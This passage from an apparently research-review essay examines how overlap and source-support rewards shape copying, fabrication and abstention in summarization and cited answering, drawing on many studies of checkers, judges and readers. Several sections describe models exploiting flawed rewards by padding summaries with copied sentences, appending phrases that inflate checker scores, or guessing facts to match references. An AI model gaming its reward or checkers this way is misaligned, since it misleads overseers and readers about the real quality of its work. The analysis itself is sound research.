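XSum has the opposite problem. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators check 500 of its reference summaries and found fabrications in 76.9% of them. In 73.1% of the summaries, the journalist had added something that wasn't in the article, and 7.4% misrepresented the article's content. The 76.9% figure is conservative because it includes a summary only if all three annotators marked at least one word in common. Roit and colleagues later asked raters about 100 XSum references and got nearly the same result under a different rule. Raters judged the summary fully supported by the article in only 23.6% of their ratings.

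This happens because XSum uses each article's opening sentence as the summary of the rest. Reporters introduce people, places and dates in that sentence, then treat them as known in the rest of the story. Without its opening sentence, for example, the article about the London mayoral race begins with "The Richmond Park and North Kingston MP", which refers to someone the missing sentence introduced.

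Most of these additions are probably true. Maynez and colleagues presumed so and left the references out of their fact check. The additions do harm in training, because a reward for overlap encourages a model to supply a first name, a job title or a year even when it is guessing. One system generated a summary of the article in which "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor. The first name, the party and the result were all wrong, but the summary still scored 45.7 on ROUGE-1.

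However, the highest ROUGE score for that article, 66.7, went to an accurate summary. Across all the summaries in the study, ROUGE had a weak positive correlation with faithfulness, between 0.16 and 0.20, compared with 0.43 for an entailment classifier. Better systems tend to match more of the reference's words and fabricate less, so a ROUGE reward on XSum may well improve a poor model in both respects.

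In two studies, improving faithfulness directly lowered ROUGE scores. Maynez and colleagues used the entailment classifier to pick one of four systems' summaries for each article. Compared with the best single system, this raised the share of faithful summaries from 26.9% to 31.5% but lowered ROUGE-1 from 38.4 to 35.9. Some of that drop was inevitable because the other three systems had lower ROUGE scores. Roit and colleagues' result is stronger evidence of a conflict. Their entailment reward roughly doubled the share of summaries that raters found supported, but ROUGE-1 fell from 45.3 to 41.8, so a ROUGE reward would have penalized the change.

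The kind of error also seems to depend on the references. In *FEQA*, Durmus and colleagues found that summarizers trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles more often contradicted the source, while those trained on XSum more often added information that wasn't in it. These models learned by imitating reference summaries, but a reference-overlap reward scores summaries against the same texts.

### What happened when researchers trained on ROUGE

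A supervised model learns to predict the next word of a reference, but researchers then grade it on the ROUGE score of whole summaries. To fix this mismatch, Paulus and colleagues made ROUGE-L the reward. For each article, the model wrote one summary by random sampling and another by always taking the likeliest word, and the training made the sampled summary more probable if it had the higher score. A third version combined this reward with ordinary supervised training. Five people rated each model's summaries of 100 articles on a scale of 1 to 10.

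| Training (CNN and Daily Mail) | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on the reward scored highest but wrote the worst summaries. Its summary about Button breaks down into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." It also reads as if Button had finished ahead of Nico Rosberg in a race that Button never started. This summary still scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, against 41.6 for the supervised model's. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped in mid-sentence.

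Adding supervised training back solved the readability problem, much as a KL penalty does in later work. The paper is good evidence that a model can match more words while writing worse. But it doesn't measure copying or faithfulness, so it doesn't show whether the reward made the model copy.

*Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization* (2018) combined a ROUGE reward with a second reward for new wording. The summaries became much more abstractive, and their ROUGE scores stayed close to the best of the time. So on these articles, a ROUGE reward at least allows rewording if something else in the training encourages it.

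Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, measured copying and compared three rewards. The first was plain ROUGE-L. The second was a version of ROUGE that gave more weight to important words, which a separate program had learned to spot from the answers in a reading-comprehension test. The third, an entailment reward, used a classifier to check each sentence of the output against the reference summary rather than the article, so it didn't measure whether the article supported the output.

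They reasoned that the article supports the reference, so whatever follows from the reference must also follow from the article. Using the whole article had worked less well, probably because the classifier had never been trained on such long texts. The reasoning holds only if the article supports everything in the reference. On XSum, the same reward would also reward fabrications that follow from details the journalist added. Even when the article fully supports the reference, a true statement earns nothing if the journalist left it out of the reference.

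They also multiplied the reward by the ratio of the output's length to the reference's, because very short sentences got misleadingly high entailment scores. This discourages the omissions that were a problem in later experiments, but the formula as printed has no upper limit, so it gives extra reward to summaries longer than the reference.

| Training (CNN and Daily Mail) | ROUGE-1 | New word pairs (%) | New four-word runs (%) |
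|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 39.41 | 2.23 | 8.81 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 39.99 | 2.69 | 10.23 |
| Weighted ROUGE reward | 40.36 | 2.37 | 9.50 |
| Entailment reward | 39.53 | 2.63 | 10.26 |

"New" means that the words don't occur together in the article. All four models copied nearly everything, but none of the rewards increased copying, and plain ROUGE slightly reduced it. This is compatible with the idea that extractive references encourage extraction, because the supervised model already took almost 98% of its word pairs from the article, and the people who wrote the highlights probably took fewer. If so, rewarding a model for matching its references will reduce copying, though here the reduction was small.

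In a comparison of 100 summaries, people preferred the model trained on both new rewards to an earlier system, by 55 to 34 for relevance and 54 to 33 for readability. They were asked to consider whether a summary was correct when judging relevance, but they did not rate faithfulness separately. Maynez and colleagues complained that researchers who used entailment or question answering as a reward had not tested whether it made summaries more faithful.

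Gunasekara and colleagues built their rewards on question answering in 2021. Roit and colleagues group this work with Pasunuru and Bansal's because both use rewards that compare the summary with the reference and so depend on reliable references.

Question answering can instead be used to check a summary against the source, but early versions worked poorly. Maynez and colleagues used one program to write questions from a summary and another to answer them from the article. Agreement between these answers and the summary's correlated with faithfulness at only 0.04. In one nonsensical summary, a coal mine in South Yorkshire collapsed because of "the loss of a coal mine". It passed because the generated question was what type of mine had collapsed, and the answer from the article, "coal", matched the summary.

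### Checkers that track copied wording

Source-support rewards don't use reference texts, so they avoid the faults of those texts. But they do have the faults of the checkers that score support, and a common fault is counting copied wording as support.

*Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) tested two entailment checkers, FactCC and DAE, on 16 systems' summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. People had already rated these summaries for faithfulness. FactCC's scores had correlations of 0.36 with the human ratings and 0.59 with density, the measure of long verbatim copying. For DAE, the figures were 0.38 and 0.76.

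Some correlation between DAE's scores and density is expected, since copied sentences really are more faithful. Density predicted the human ratings about as well as DAE did, so its correlation with them must have been near 0.38. DAE's scores correlated with density about twice as strongly as the human ratings did. Noise in the human ratings may explain part of this difference, but probably not all of it.

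The researchers then tested how often each measure correctly identified the more faithful of two systems. They repeated the test on a group of systems that were both faithful and relatively abstractive.

| Measure | Correct, all pairs (%) | Correct, faithful and abstractive systems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0 | 40.5 |
| FactCC | 78.9 | 38.3 |
| DAE | 80.4 | 37.9 |
| Checker trained to ignore density | 85.3 | 59.2 |

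Over all pairs, measuring how much a system copied worked as well as either trained checker. Among the faithful and abstractive systems, all three did worse than chance. The cutoff for "abstractive" was loose. It included any system with a density below 30, which even summaries made only of copied twenty-word sentences would meet. The group is also small, so the exact percentages don't mean much. But good modern summarizers are faithful and abstractive, and the checkers couldn't rank systems of this kind.

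Durmus and colleagues trained the checker in the last row together with a second predictor, which tried to work out a summary's density from the checker's internal activity. They adjusted the checker to make this predictor fail. The correlation with density fell to 0.28, and the rankings improved in both groups. Researchers can therefore at least reduce a checker's bias towards copied wording, though 59% is still a poor score on a test where guessing gives 50%.

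Checkers for chatbot replies had similar problems with length. On one set of conversations, scores from a checker called USL-H correlated about as strongly with the length of the reply (0.51) as with human ratings (0.50).

### Newer checkers and model judges

These checkers are now old, and researchers have since moved to larger ones or prompt a language model to judge the text. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested five specialized checkers and a prompted language model, GPT-4o-mini. They took summaries that people had marked as unfaithful and compared human corrections of the errors with GPT-4 edits that reworded the summary or added a sentence from the source but left the error in place.

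Four of the five specialized checkers scored summaries much higher when a sentence from the source was added, often by at least as much as when the error was corrected. Appending the words "the document discusses", which add no content, also raised the scores from four of the five by 0.1 to 0.15 on average, about as much as a real correction. A model in training would eventually find such tricks.

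GPT-4o-mini did much better. It gave corrected summaries higher scores, and harmless rewording mostly didn't affect its scores. But its own knowledge sometimes did. When Ramprasad and Wallace gave it documents that contradicted well-known facts, it more often scored a true but unsupported summary above a supported one, though only in about 3% of cases.

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein ran a similar test on long documents in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025). GPT-4o rewrote human-written summaries in ways meant to keep their meaning. The table gives average scores for summaries of judgments by the European Court of Human Rights.

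| Checker | Original | Paraphrased | Unrelated source sentence added | Rewritten with negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.40 |

In the paraphrase column, three of the six checkers lowered their scores by between a quarter and almost a half when only the wording had changed. The other three didn't. An automatic test found contradictions with the original in 0.4% of the paraphrased sentences, so the paraphrases were probably accurate. The drops were mostly in legal text. On summaries of science fiction stories, AlignScore's average fell only from 0.18 to 0.16.

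The other two columns are weaker evidence of bias. These scores are averages over sentences, and the legal summaries had about four sentences each. Adding one perfectly supported sentence would lift an average of 0.52 to about 0.61, which is more than AlignScore's rise. This encourages padding summaries with copied sentences, but it isn't a checker error. Some of the negation rewrites were also wrong. In the paper's example, "learn from observations" became "do not learn from observations", which a checker should reject.

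Together, the two studies suggest that the best current checkers accept ordinary paraphrase. But some LLM judges penalize claims that have to be inferred from the source. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reports that GPT-4o mini scored faithfulness strictly and required explicit support in the source, not just support that a reader could infer. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) found the same tendency in a judge that rated interpretations of people's statements. The judge marked down sound inferences about feelings and causes because they were "not explicitly stated", although human raters had accepted them. It also gave top marks to responses that people considered weak but that stayed close to the original wording.

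So the same model can avoid penalizing rewording but still penalize inference. This is especially bad for synthesis, because combining two passages usually means stating a connection that neither states explicitly, like the cause of the closure in the Mill Road paraphrase.

Judges that compare the overall quality of summaries have other biases. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four language models judge pairs of summaries of 200 Guardian science articles. The longer summary won 74% of the time. When the researchers held all summaries to a tenth of the article's length, its win rate fell to 57%, but the order of the summaries began to matter. Swapping them reversed the verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. Zarei and colleagues think judges choose by position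 when they can't find a difference in quality.

Such judges also don't consistently favor or disfavor human-written references. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) reports that the fewer words a machine summary shared with the human one, the more often judges preferred the machine summary. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), however, judges preferred human summaries in 70% to 95% of comparisons, and crowd workers mostly agreed. The results may differ partly because the first study drew on the CNN and Daily Mail highlights, which people have also ranked below an article's first three sentences. Neither result is about copying from the source, so they don't show whether rewarding overall quality would encourage it.

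### How a false rejection trains paraphrase away

A checker that rejects sound paraphrases does more harm as a reward than as a measuring instrument. Let f be the share of a model's own sentences that the source really supports. Let a be the share of these that the checker accepts, and b the share of unsupported sentences that it accepts by mistake. If copied sentences always pass, their advantage over the model's own sentences is

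gap = 1 − f a − (1 − f) b

With a perfect checker, a is 1 and b is 0, so the gap is 1 − f, the model's real error rate, and the model can close it by learning to paraphrase better. But if the checker accepts only 90% of sound paraphrases, a gap of 0.1 remains even when every paraphrase is sound. The model can remove that gap by copying, but not by writing better.

A KL penalty limits the damage. With the reward formula from Ziegler and colleagues, the best possible policy gives each output a probability proportional to

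ρ(y given x) × exp(r / β)

where ρ is the model from before the training. Training to that point therefore multiplies the odds of a paraphrase against a copy by exp(−gap / β). Suppose the gap is 0.14, which is how much AlignScore's average fell when GPT-4o paraphrased the legal summaries, and β is 0.1. A model that began by paraphrasing half the time would end up doing so about one time in five. With β at 0.02, it would be less than one time in a thousand, and every one of those lost paraphrases could have been accurate. With MiniCheck, which scored the paraphrases 0.01 higher than the originals, the proportions would hardly change.

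Strictness therefore has different effects in training and in evaluation. *MÖVE* suggests that a strict judge may be preferable for public administration, where an unsupported claim can do damage. That is reasonable for grading finished systems, but using the same judge as a reward would teach a model to stay close to the source's wording. A lenient judge lets fabrications through, and *Faithfulness metric fusion* (2025) cites several studies in which language models were too ready to call a text faithful. Raising the threshold for acceptance lowers b, but it usually lowers a as well.

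### An experiment that would settle it

All of this evidence comes from comparisons in which several things changed at once. XSum and the CNN and Daily Mail collection differ in publisher, summary length and how many facts the references add to the articles, so we can't tell how much of a model's behaviour comes from the references alone.

Roit and colleagues came closest to isolating it when they trained T5 only on references that their classifier accepted. Copying hardly changed, but human raters saw little improvement. A likely reason is that the filter was too lenient. It kept 60% of the references, although raters found only about 24% of a test sample supported, so around three in five of the references it kept probably still included claims that their articles didn't support. The model also learned by imitation, without a reward.

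A proper test would use one set of articles, with three references of about equal length for each. The first would copy sentences from the article, the second would reword the same content, and the third would add one invented detail to the second. Researchers would then train copies of the same model with the same overlap reward, each on one type of reference. People would check whether the articles supported the resulting summaries, while a program measured coverage and density. Current language models could draft the references cheaply, but people would have to check the reworded ones, since an unnoticed error there would spoil the comparison.

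If the reward only teaches the model to write like its references, copying should rise with the first set, fabrication should rise with the third, and the second should produce faithful summaries in new words. If copying also rises with the second set, that would be much stronger evidence than we have now that models copy whenever they can. Two more runs on the same articles could use source-support rewards, one with a checker that accepts paraphrases and one with a checker that often rejects them. Comparing the two runs would show how much copying comes from the checker's mistakes and how much remains when the checker makes few.

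## What copying costs the reader

The three views also disagree about how much it harms readers if a reward does make a model copy more. The evidence suggests that the harm depends on the task. It can be small for a summary of one news article. When Iyer and Caragea made language models copy more from each article, their annotators found the summaries no less readable. Copying does more harm when an answer has to combine several passages, be short, or suit a reader the source was not written for.

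### Five kinds of answer

In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) defined five kinds of answer, ranging from pure copying to free writing, and used them to measure these drawbacks.

- Extracts are passages from the sources with nothing added, as on a page of search results.
- Quoted answers string together word-for-word quotations, in quotation marks, with as few other words as possible. CopyPasteLLM aims at something similar.
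- Paraphrased answers reword the quotations but must give exactly the same information. They can't leave anything out or draw a conclusion.
- Entailed answers can leave things out and draw conclusions, but every sentence must follow from the quotations it cites.
- Abstractive answers can also add claims without a citation. This is a special use of the word, which in research on summaries only means newly worded.

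To make the answers comparable, the researchers based all five on the same quotations. GPT-4 wrote ten quoted answers to each question, and the researchers kept the one with the fewest unquoted words. GPT-4 then rewrote it as a paraphrased, an entailed and an abstractive answer. The researchers also tested two systems that worked differently. In one, GPT-4 answered without sources and a Google tool then added citations. The other was Google's Gemini chatbot as it was in August and September 2024.

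The 480 questions came from four sets: ordinary Google searches, searches with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader, questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, and health questions with passages from WebMD. Thirty-one crowd workers rated each answer's fluency and usefulness from 1 to 3. They also judged whether the citations supported everything in each sentence, and were timed as they did so.

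| Kind of answer | Average words | Fully supported sentences (%) | Citations per cited sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts | 236 | – | – |
| Quoted | 57 | 90.3 | 1.19 |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 88.7 | 1.33 |
| Entailed | 33 | 85.2 | 1.90 |
| Abstractive | 38 | 76.2 | 1.75 |
| GPT-4, citations added later | 34 | 43.5 | 3.14 |
| Gemini | 48 | 16.8 | 1.00 |

The percentages follow from the paper's counts of unsupported sentences. Elsewhere the paper gives a slightly lower figure for Gemini, 15.0%.

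Worledge and colleagues report that as answers went from extractive to abstractive, perceived usefulness rose by as much as 200%, the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as 50%, and checking a sentence took up to three times as long. The 200% figure is hard to take literally, because on a scale from 1 to 3 an average can rise that much only if every set of extracts gets a 1 and every answer at the abstractive end gets a 3. They may have rescaled the ratings, or meant that usefulness doubled.

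These figures also exaggerate how much quoting hurts readers. The 200% comes from comparing quoted answers with raw extracts, which were four times as long and often contained irrelevant material. In the researchers' sample of 554 quoted answers, about three quarters got the top rating for usefulness. Most of the fall in proper citation comes from answers whose citations were added after writing. Among the kinds of answers that started from quotations, the share of supported sentences fell only from 90% to 76%.

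### Two films, a blood test and a church

Quoted answers failed in different ways on different questions. One question was whether the directors of two films, *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division*, came from the same country. The quoted answer was four quotations about the films and their directors, with no conclusion about whether the countries were the same. The paraphrased answer was longer and also had no conclusion. The entailed answer began with "No" and named an Argentine director and a British one.

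Another question was how often someone with diabetes should check their blood sugar. The quoted answer contained nine quotations and about 140 words, including instructions for putting a drop of blood on a test strip. The entailed version had about 70 words but left out the statement that people may need to check throughout the day, one of the few details about frequency. Condensing makes an answer more useful only if the model keeps the right details, and models trained with entailment rewards have sometimes dropped too many.

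The third example was a request to explain the Episcopal Church's hierarchy to a third-grader. The quoted answer contained "synodical governance" and "bicameral General Convention", since few web pages about church government are written for children. The paraphrased answer described a "big meeting" every three years. The entailed answer compared the church to a big team and said its members make sure everyone agrees. The source mentions only shared authority, so simplifying the wording seems to have introduced an error.

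Worledge and colleagues categorized the problems in the quoted answers that received less than the top rating. An answer could have more than one problem.

| Questions | Below top rating | Too long (%) | No conclusion (%) | Wrong style (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google searches | 40 of 131 | 37.5 | 10.0 | 2.5 |
| For a third-grader | 39 of 141 | 43.6 | 7.7 | 71.8 |
| Several articles | 40 of 153 | 62.5 | 52.5 | 0 |
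| Health | 25 of 129 | 80.0 | 8.0 | 0 |

For ordinary searches, about half of the failures had little to do with quoting. Either the search found no good source, or GPT-4 missed the answer in the sources it had. Copying also doesn't always make a text longer or harder to read. *AugAbEx* (2025) compared extractive summaries of legal documents with summaries written by experts. In four collections, the two kinds were about equally long. In another, the extractive summaries were longer but had better readability scores, because the experts wrote in clipped phrases.

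### Useful answers that add nothing

When the quoted answer missed the top rating for usefulness, the paraphrased answer got it 65.4% of the time and the entailed answer 89.6%. Part of this improvement would have happened anyway, because some quoted answers just had a harsh rater, but that can't explain the 24-point gap between paraphrased and entailed answers.

Raters also found Entailed answers about as useful as Gemini's, although citations supported 85% of the sentences in Entailed answers and only about one in six of Gemini's. So answers become less useful when a model isn't allowed to condense or draw conclusions, but requiring it to support what it writes does little to reduce their usefulness.

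A source-support reward with a good checker would accept the "No" in the film answer because it follows from the quotations. A reward for copied words would not accept it, nor would a checker that requires the source to state every claim explicitly. So in principle, a reward can require support without making answers much less useful.

Errors in entailed answers, however, are harder to see. Two thirds of the unsupported sentences in quoted answers had no citation, which a reader notices at once. In entailed answers, four out of five unsupported sentences had a citation that didn't cover everything in the sentence. Such sentences made up about 12% of all sentences in entailed answers, compared with 3% in quoted answers.

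GPT-4 wrote the study's answers from prompts, so the results show which kinds of answer readers like, but not which kind a model would learn to write from a reward. The workers rated whether an answer seemed useful but didn't check whether it was true.

Other evidence suggests that this second gap is serious. *Search Arena* (2025) found that users of AI search liked answers with irrelevant citations almost as much as answers with supporting ones. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) is somewhat more encouraging. It found that people preferred fewer but more varied citations and marked answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list, though readers can spot such a mismatch without opening a source.

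### Search assistants that copied

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, found a conflict between copying and usefulness in four commercial search assistants. They put 1,450 questions to each assistant, and 34 annotators judged the answers. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

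| Assistant | Perceived usefulness (1–5) | Accurate citations (%) | Similarity to cited text (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5 | 44.1 |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0 | 30.0 |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 72.7 | 22.3 |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6 | 28.6 |

The assistants with more accurate citations seemed less useful, with a correlation of −0.96. Liu and colleagues suggest that copying caused both the accuracy and the lower usefulness. Copied sentences nearly always match their source, but they may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat gave a mostly irrelevant answer, copying accurately cited statements about biological evolution.

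The example is convincing, but the correlation is weak evidence because it rests on four products that differed in many other ways. Their usefulness ratings were all within 0.3 points of one another, and Perplexity copied less than YouChat but was rated slightly less useful. In Worledge and colleagues' study, 95% to 100% of citations were accurate in every kind of answer that started from quotations, including abstractive ones, so the conflict isn't inevitable.

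All four assistants are now very old by the field's standards, but the study still shows that copying fails on questions that no single page answers. The assistants seemed most useful on questions with a short answer in Wikipedia (4.62) and less useful on essay questions, debates, how-to questions and requests for explanations (4.43).

### Combining a hundred documents

Current models are much better at finding and quoting sources, but a recent test suggests that requiring them to support their claims can still make a synthesis overly cautious. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) gave three AI tools all 102 articles from a published review of the Spanish plume, a weather pattern linked to severe storms in Europe. The tools were NotebookLM, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.

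Each tool had to write a critical synthesis on ten themes, using only the articles and giving a source and page for every claim. Two experts then rated the results from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had written each one. Expert A was the published review's lead author, and expert B hadn't worked on it.

| Tool | Direct quotations | Articles cited | Accuracy (A, B) | Insight (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
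| NotebookLM | 2 | 41 | 4.2, 3.7 | 3.4, 2.3 |
| Codex | 0 | 27 | 3.7, 3.8 | 3.2, 2.4 |
| Claude Code | Many | 79 | 4.3, 3.6 | 4.2, 2.5 |

Both experts rated every synthesis higher for accuracy than for insight, although Expert A's two ratings for Claude's were almost equal. Expert B called the texts "fine, but quite uninsightful". Al Kalbani and colleagues partly blamed their own prompt, which penalized unsupported statements but did not reward justified interpretation. Quoting therefore became the safest way to comply, because any paraphrase could introduce an error.

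A source-support reward creates much the same incentive, so this is a plausible warning about training. But the quotation counts don't fit the explanation very well. Codex quoted nothing and was no more insightful than NotebookLM, while Claude quoted extensively and got the highest insight rating from both experts. The tools may have been cautious about interpretation whether they quoted or not. The study had no comparison run without the rules, so we can't tell how much the prompt mattered.

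The rules also failed to prevent some errors. All three tools overstated how far the literature agreed, although the prompt told them not to claim a consensus without evidence. One tool described the plume as a warm, moist layer, as several of the articles do. The original definition is warm, dry air above a moist layer. A support checker would accept this mistake because the sources contain it.

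Combining documents is hard even without pressure to copy. *DeepSynth-Eval* (2026) tested models on writing survey reports from over 100 documents, with the right sources supplied, and the best scores were below 40%. Having GPT-5.2 work in several steps instead of one raised its score from 28.3 to 33.3, and the same change raised a Qwen model's score by almost 11 points. These scores are probably out of date, because models have improved since January 2026, but they show that a weak synthesis isn't by itself evidence of copying.

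### The time it takes to check

Defenders of copying argue that a quotation is easier to check than a paraphrase. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026) points out that a quotation and a deduction can both count as supported but need very different levels of scrutiny.

In Worledge and colleagues' study, paraphrasing a quoted answer raised the time to check a sentence by over 40%. GPT-4 sentences with citations added later took three times as long to check as quoted ones. Checking time also rose among fully supported sentences, so errors don't explain the increase. But entailed answers contain fewer sentences, so a whole entailed answer took about as long to check as a whole quoted one, or somewhat longer.

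The comparison slightly favors quoting, because the instructions assured the workers that every quotation was exact. Quotations from real tools aren't always exact. When Al Kalbani and colleagues asked for one supporting quotation per article, Codex and Claude made no wording errors, but NotebookLM altered 7 of its 101 quotations.

Faster checking helps only if readers still catch the errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge AI answers about three articles on wildlife conservation. The researchers had deliberately made about 30% of the answers wrong. One group could consult the whole article, another saw three paragraphs copied from it, and the third saw an AI's explanation of why the answer was right.

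| Evidence | Seconds per answer | Answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers caught (%) | Right answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 71.5 | 74 | 91 |
| Copied paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7 | 81 | 84 |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 86.5 | 40 | 98 |

The last two columns are estimates from the groups' average accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Readers shown copied paragraphs caught about twice as many errors as readers shown an explanation, though they also rejected more correct answers. This is good evidence for showing people the original wording, but weaker evidence against paraphrase in general, because the researchers had told the AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones.

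The copied paragraphs worked best for simple facts, such as where a study took place. For lists and summaries, readers with the whole article were significantly more accurate than readers with an explanation. They were also somewhat more accurate than readers with copied paragraphs, though that difference could be due to chance. A few paragraphs may not contain everything a reader needs to judge a list or summary.

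Copied evidence can also mislead if it is one-sided. In *eTracer* (2026), 30 people decided which sentences of an AI response to keep. When a program highlighted only supporting passages, they often kept sentences that another part of the source contradicted. When it also highlighted contradicting passages, their accuracy on the sentences they should have left out more than doubled, to 51.9%.

Outside such studies, many people don't check at all. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025) found that people who used only a chatbot for a task did almost no checking, and it found no significant link between checking and getting the right answer. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that people trusted answers more when they came with citations, even random ones, and trusted them less after checking. In the fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing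 Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people relied on the evidence but looked at it less often when they also had a written explanation. Making answers easy to check therefore helps careful readers but may only reassure the others.

### What readers understand

There is better evidence about whether rewording helps people understand. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) had Gemini simplify 31 difficult texts while trying to keep all the information. They randomly assigned 4,563 people to read the originals, the simplified versions or both, then asked them multiple-choice questions about the content.

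Lay readers given the simplified texts answered 48.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for those given the originals. The overall gain was about the same when people couldn't look back at the text. Rewording helped most with biomedical articles, where the case for copying seems strongest. The gain there was 14.6 points, compared with 5.5 for finance and 3.5 for law.

The study excluded people with a background in the subject, so specialists may gain less. A doctor may prefer the exact wording of a drug leaflet, which a patient may not understand. In several subjects, readers became more confident but understood only slightly more, which is another reason not to rely on their own ratings.

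Some of the simplified texts added definitions. One explained that emphysema damages the air sacs in the lungs, which the original didn't explain. The definition is true and helpful, but a strict support checker would reject it because it isn't in the source. The study doesn't show how much of the gain came from such additions and how much from simpler wording.

No one seems to have run a comparable test on answers that differ in how much they copy. Such a test would need at least three versions of each answer: quotations alone, the same quotations with the conclusion stated, and an entailed answer in new words. The second and third versions should give the same facts and conclusion. Some answers would contain a planted error, such as a number attached to the wrong claim. Researchers would assign the versions at random to specialists and lay readers, ask them to use the answer to make a decision,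 and record whether they decide correctly, whether they catch any planted error and how long they take.

If adding the conclusion removes most of the disadvantage of quoting, models could keep their quotations and simply finish the argument. If readers still decide better with the entailed answer, the copied wording is itself a cost. They might also decide better with entailed answers but miss more of the errors. In that case, the best choice depends on how often the model is wrong. Let w be the share of answers with an error, e the extra share of errors that readers catch when the model quotes, and d the extra share of right decisions they make from correct answers when it rewords. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, quoting is better when

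w × e > (1 − w) × d

As a rough illustration, if e is 40 points (the gap between copied paragraphs and AI explanations in Irons and colleagues' study) and d is 3.9 points (the average gain from simplification), quoting would be better when more than about 9% of answers contained an error. If d were 14.6 points, the biomedical gain, the threshold would be about 27%. If missing an error did ten times as much harm as misunderstanding a correct answer, the thresholds would fall to about 1% and 4%. These numbers come from different tasks, so they can't guide policy, but the formula implies that the case for copying gets weaker as models make fewer mistakes.

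## What happens when the reference does not cover the question

People often have questions that a document doesn't answer. Someone who reads that the council closed the Mill Road bridge because of cracks may want to know when it will reopen, but the article in the earlier example gives no date. In such cases, a copied sentence can be faithful to the reference without answering the question.

If models copy whenever they can, they will copy something irrelevant when the reference does not cover the question. Defenders of copying would want the model to decline, since the text has nothing worth copying. People who think rewards can reduce fabrication without copying need a reward that teaches a model when to decline.

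A model can respond in four ways:

- copy the nearest passage
- fill the gap from memory
- say that the text doesn't answer the question
- say so, and then offer outside knowledge marked as such

Which of these a user wants depends mostly on whether anyone could know the answer without the document. If a patient's record doesn't mention penicillin, a model's general knowledge is no help, and a guess could be fatal. The model should decline to answer and, ideally, say what is missing. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains models to decline first, then name the missing information or ask a question that would supply it.

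If a drug leaflet doesn't mention grapefruit, answering only "the leaflet doesn't say" may be dangerous, because a patient could take it to mean that grapefruit is safe. The patient also needs the relevant information from outside the leaflet, clearly marked as such. When the user doesn't care where an answer comes from, as in a quiz, the model can answer from memory without saying so. For someone searching an archive, the closest passage can help, as long as it's clear that the passage is related to their question but doesn't answer it.

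### Why overlap rewards don't teach a model to decline

Suppose someone who knows the council's plans wrote the reference answer "The bridge will reopen in March". The table shows the token F1 score for each kind of response.

| Response | Example | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | "The council closed the Mill Road bridge on Monday" | 0.27 |
| Guess | "The bridge will reopen in June" | 0.83 |
| Decline | "The article does not say" | 0.18 |
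| Decline and add | "The article does not say, but repairs like this often take months" | 0.11 |

The guess is wrong, but five of its six words match the reference answer. The refusal matches only "the". If these four responses formed one training group, the average score would be 0.35 and only the guess would score above it. Without the guess, only the copy would score above the average.

The formula can reward declining to answer. If the reference answer were "The article does not say", the refusal would score 1.0, the guess 0.18 and the copy 0.14. But training collections seldom contain such references. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *GRACE* that existing collections for answering from retrieved documents mostly supply enough evidence for every question, so models trained on them have few examples where declining is the best match.

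A source-support reward gives no credit for a guess, which is an improvement, but it gives full marks for copying an irrelevant passage. Whether it rewards declining to answer depends on the checker. If the checker looks for a supporting sentence, it will rarely find one for "The article does not say", because articles don't list what they leave out. If it looks for unsupported claims instead, it won't find any in a refusal and may give it full marks. In that case, the model can score just as well by declining questions that the text does answer. This may partly explain why the model that Pham and colleagues trained for support declined more than twice as often as before, and most of the time once they also penalized copying.

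### When a guess is worth making

The incentive to guess doesn't depend on word overlap. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and declining to answer earns 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero.

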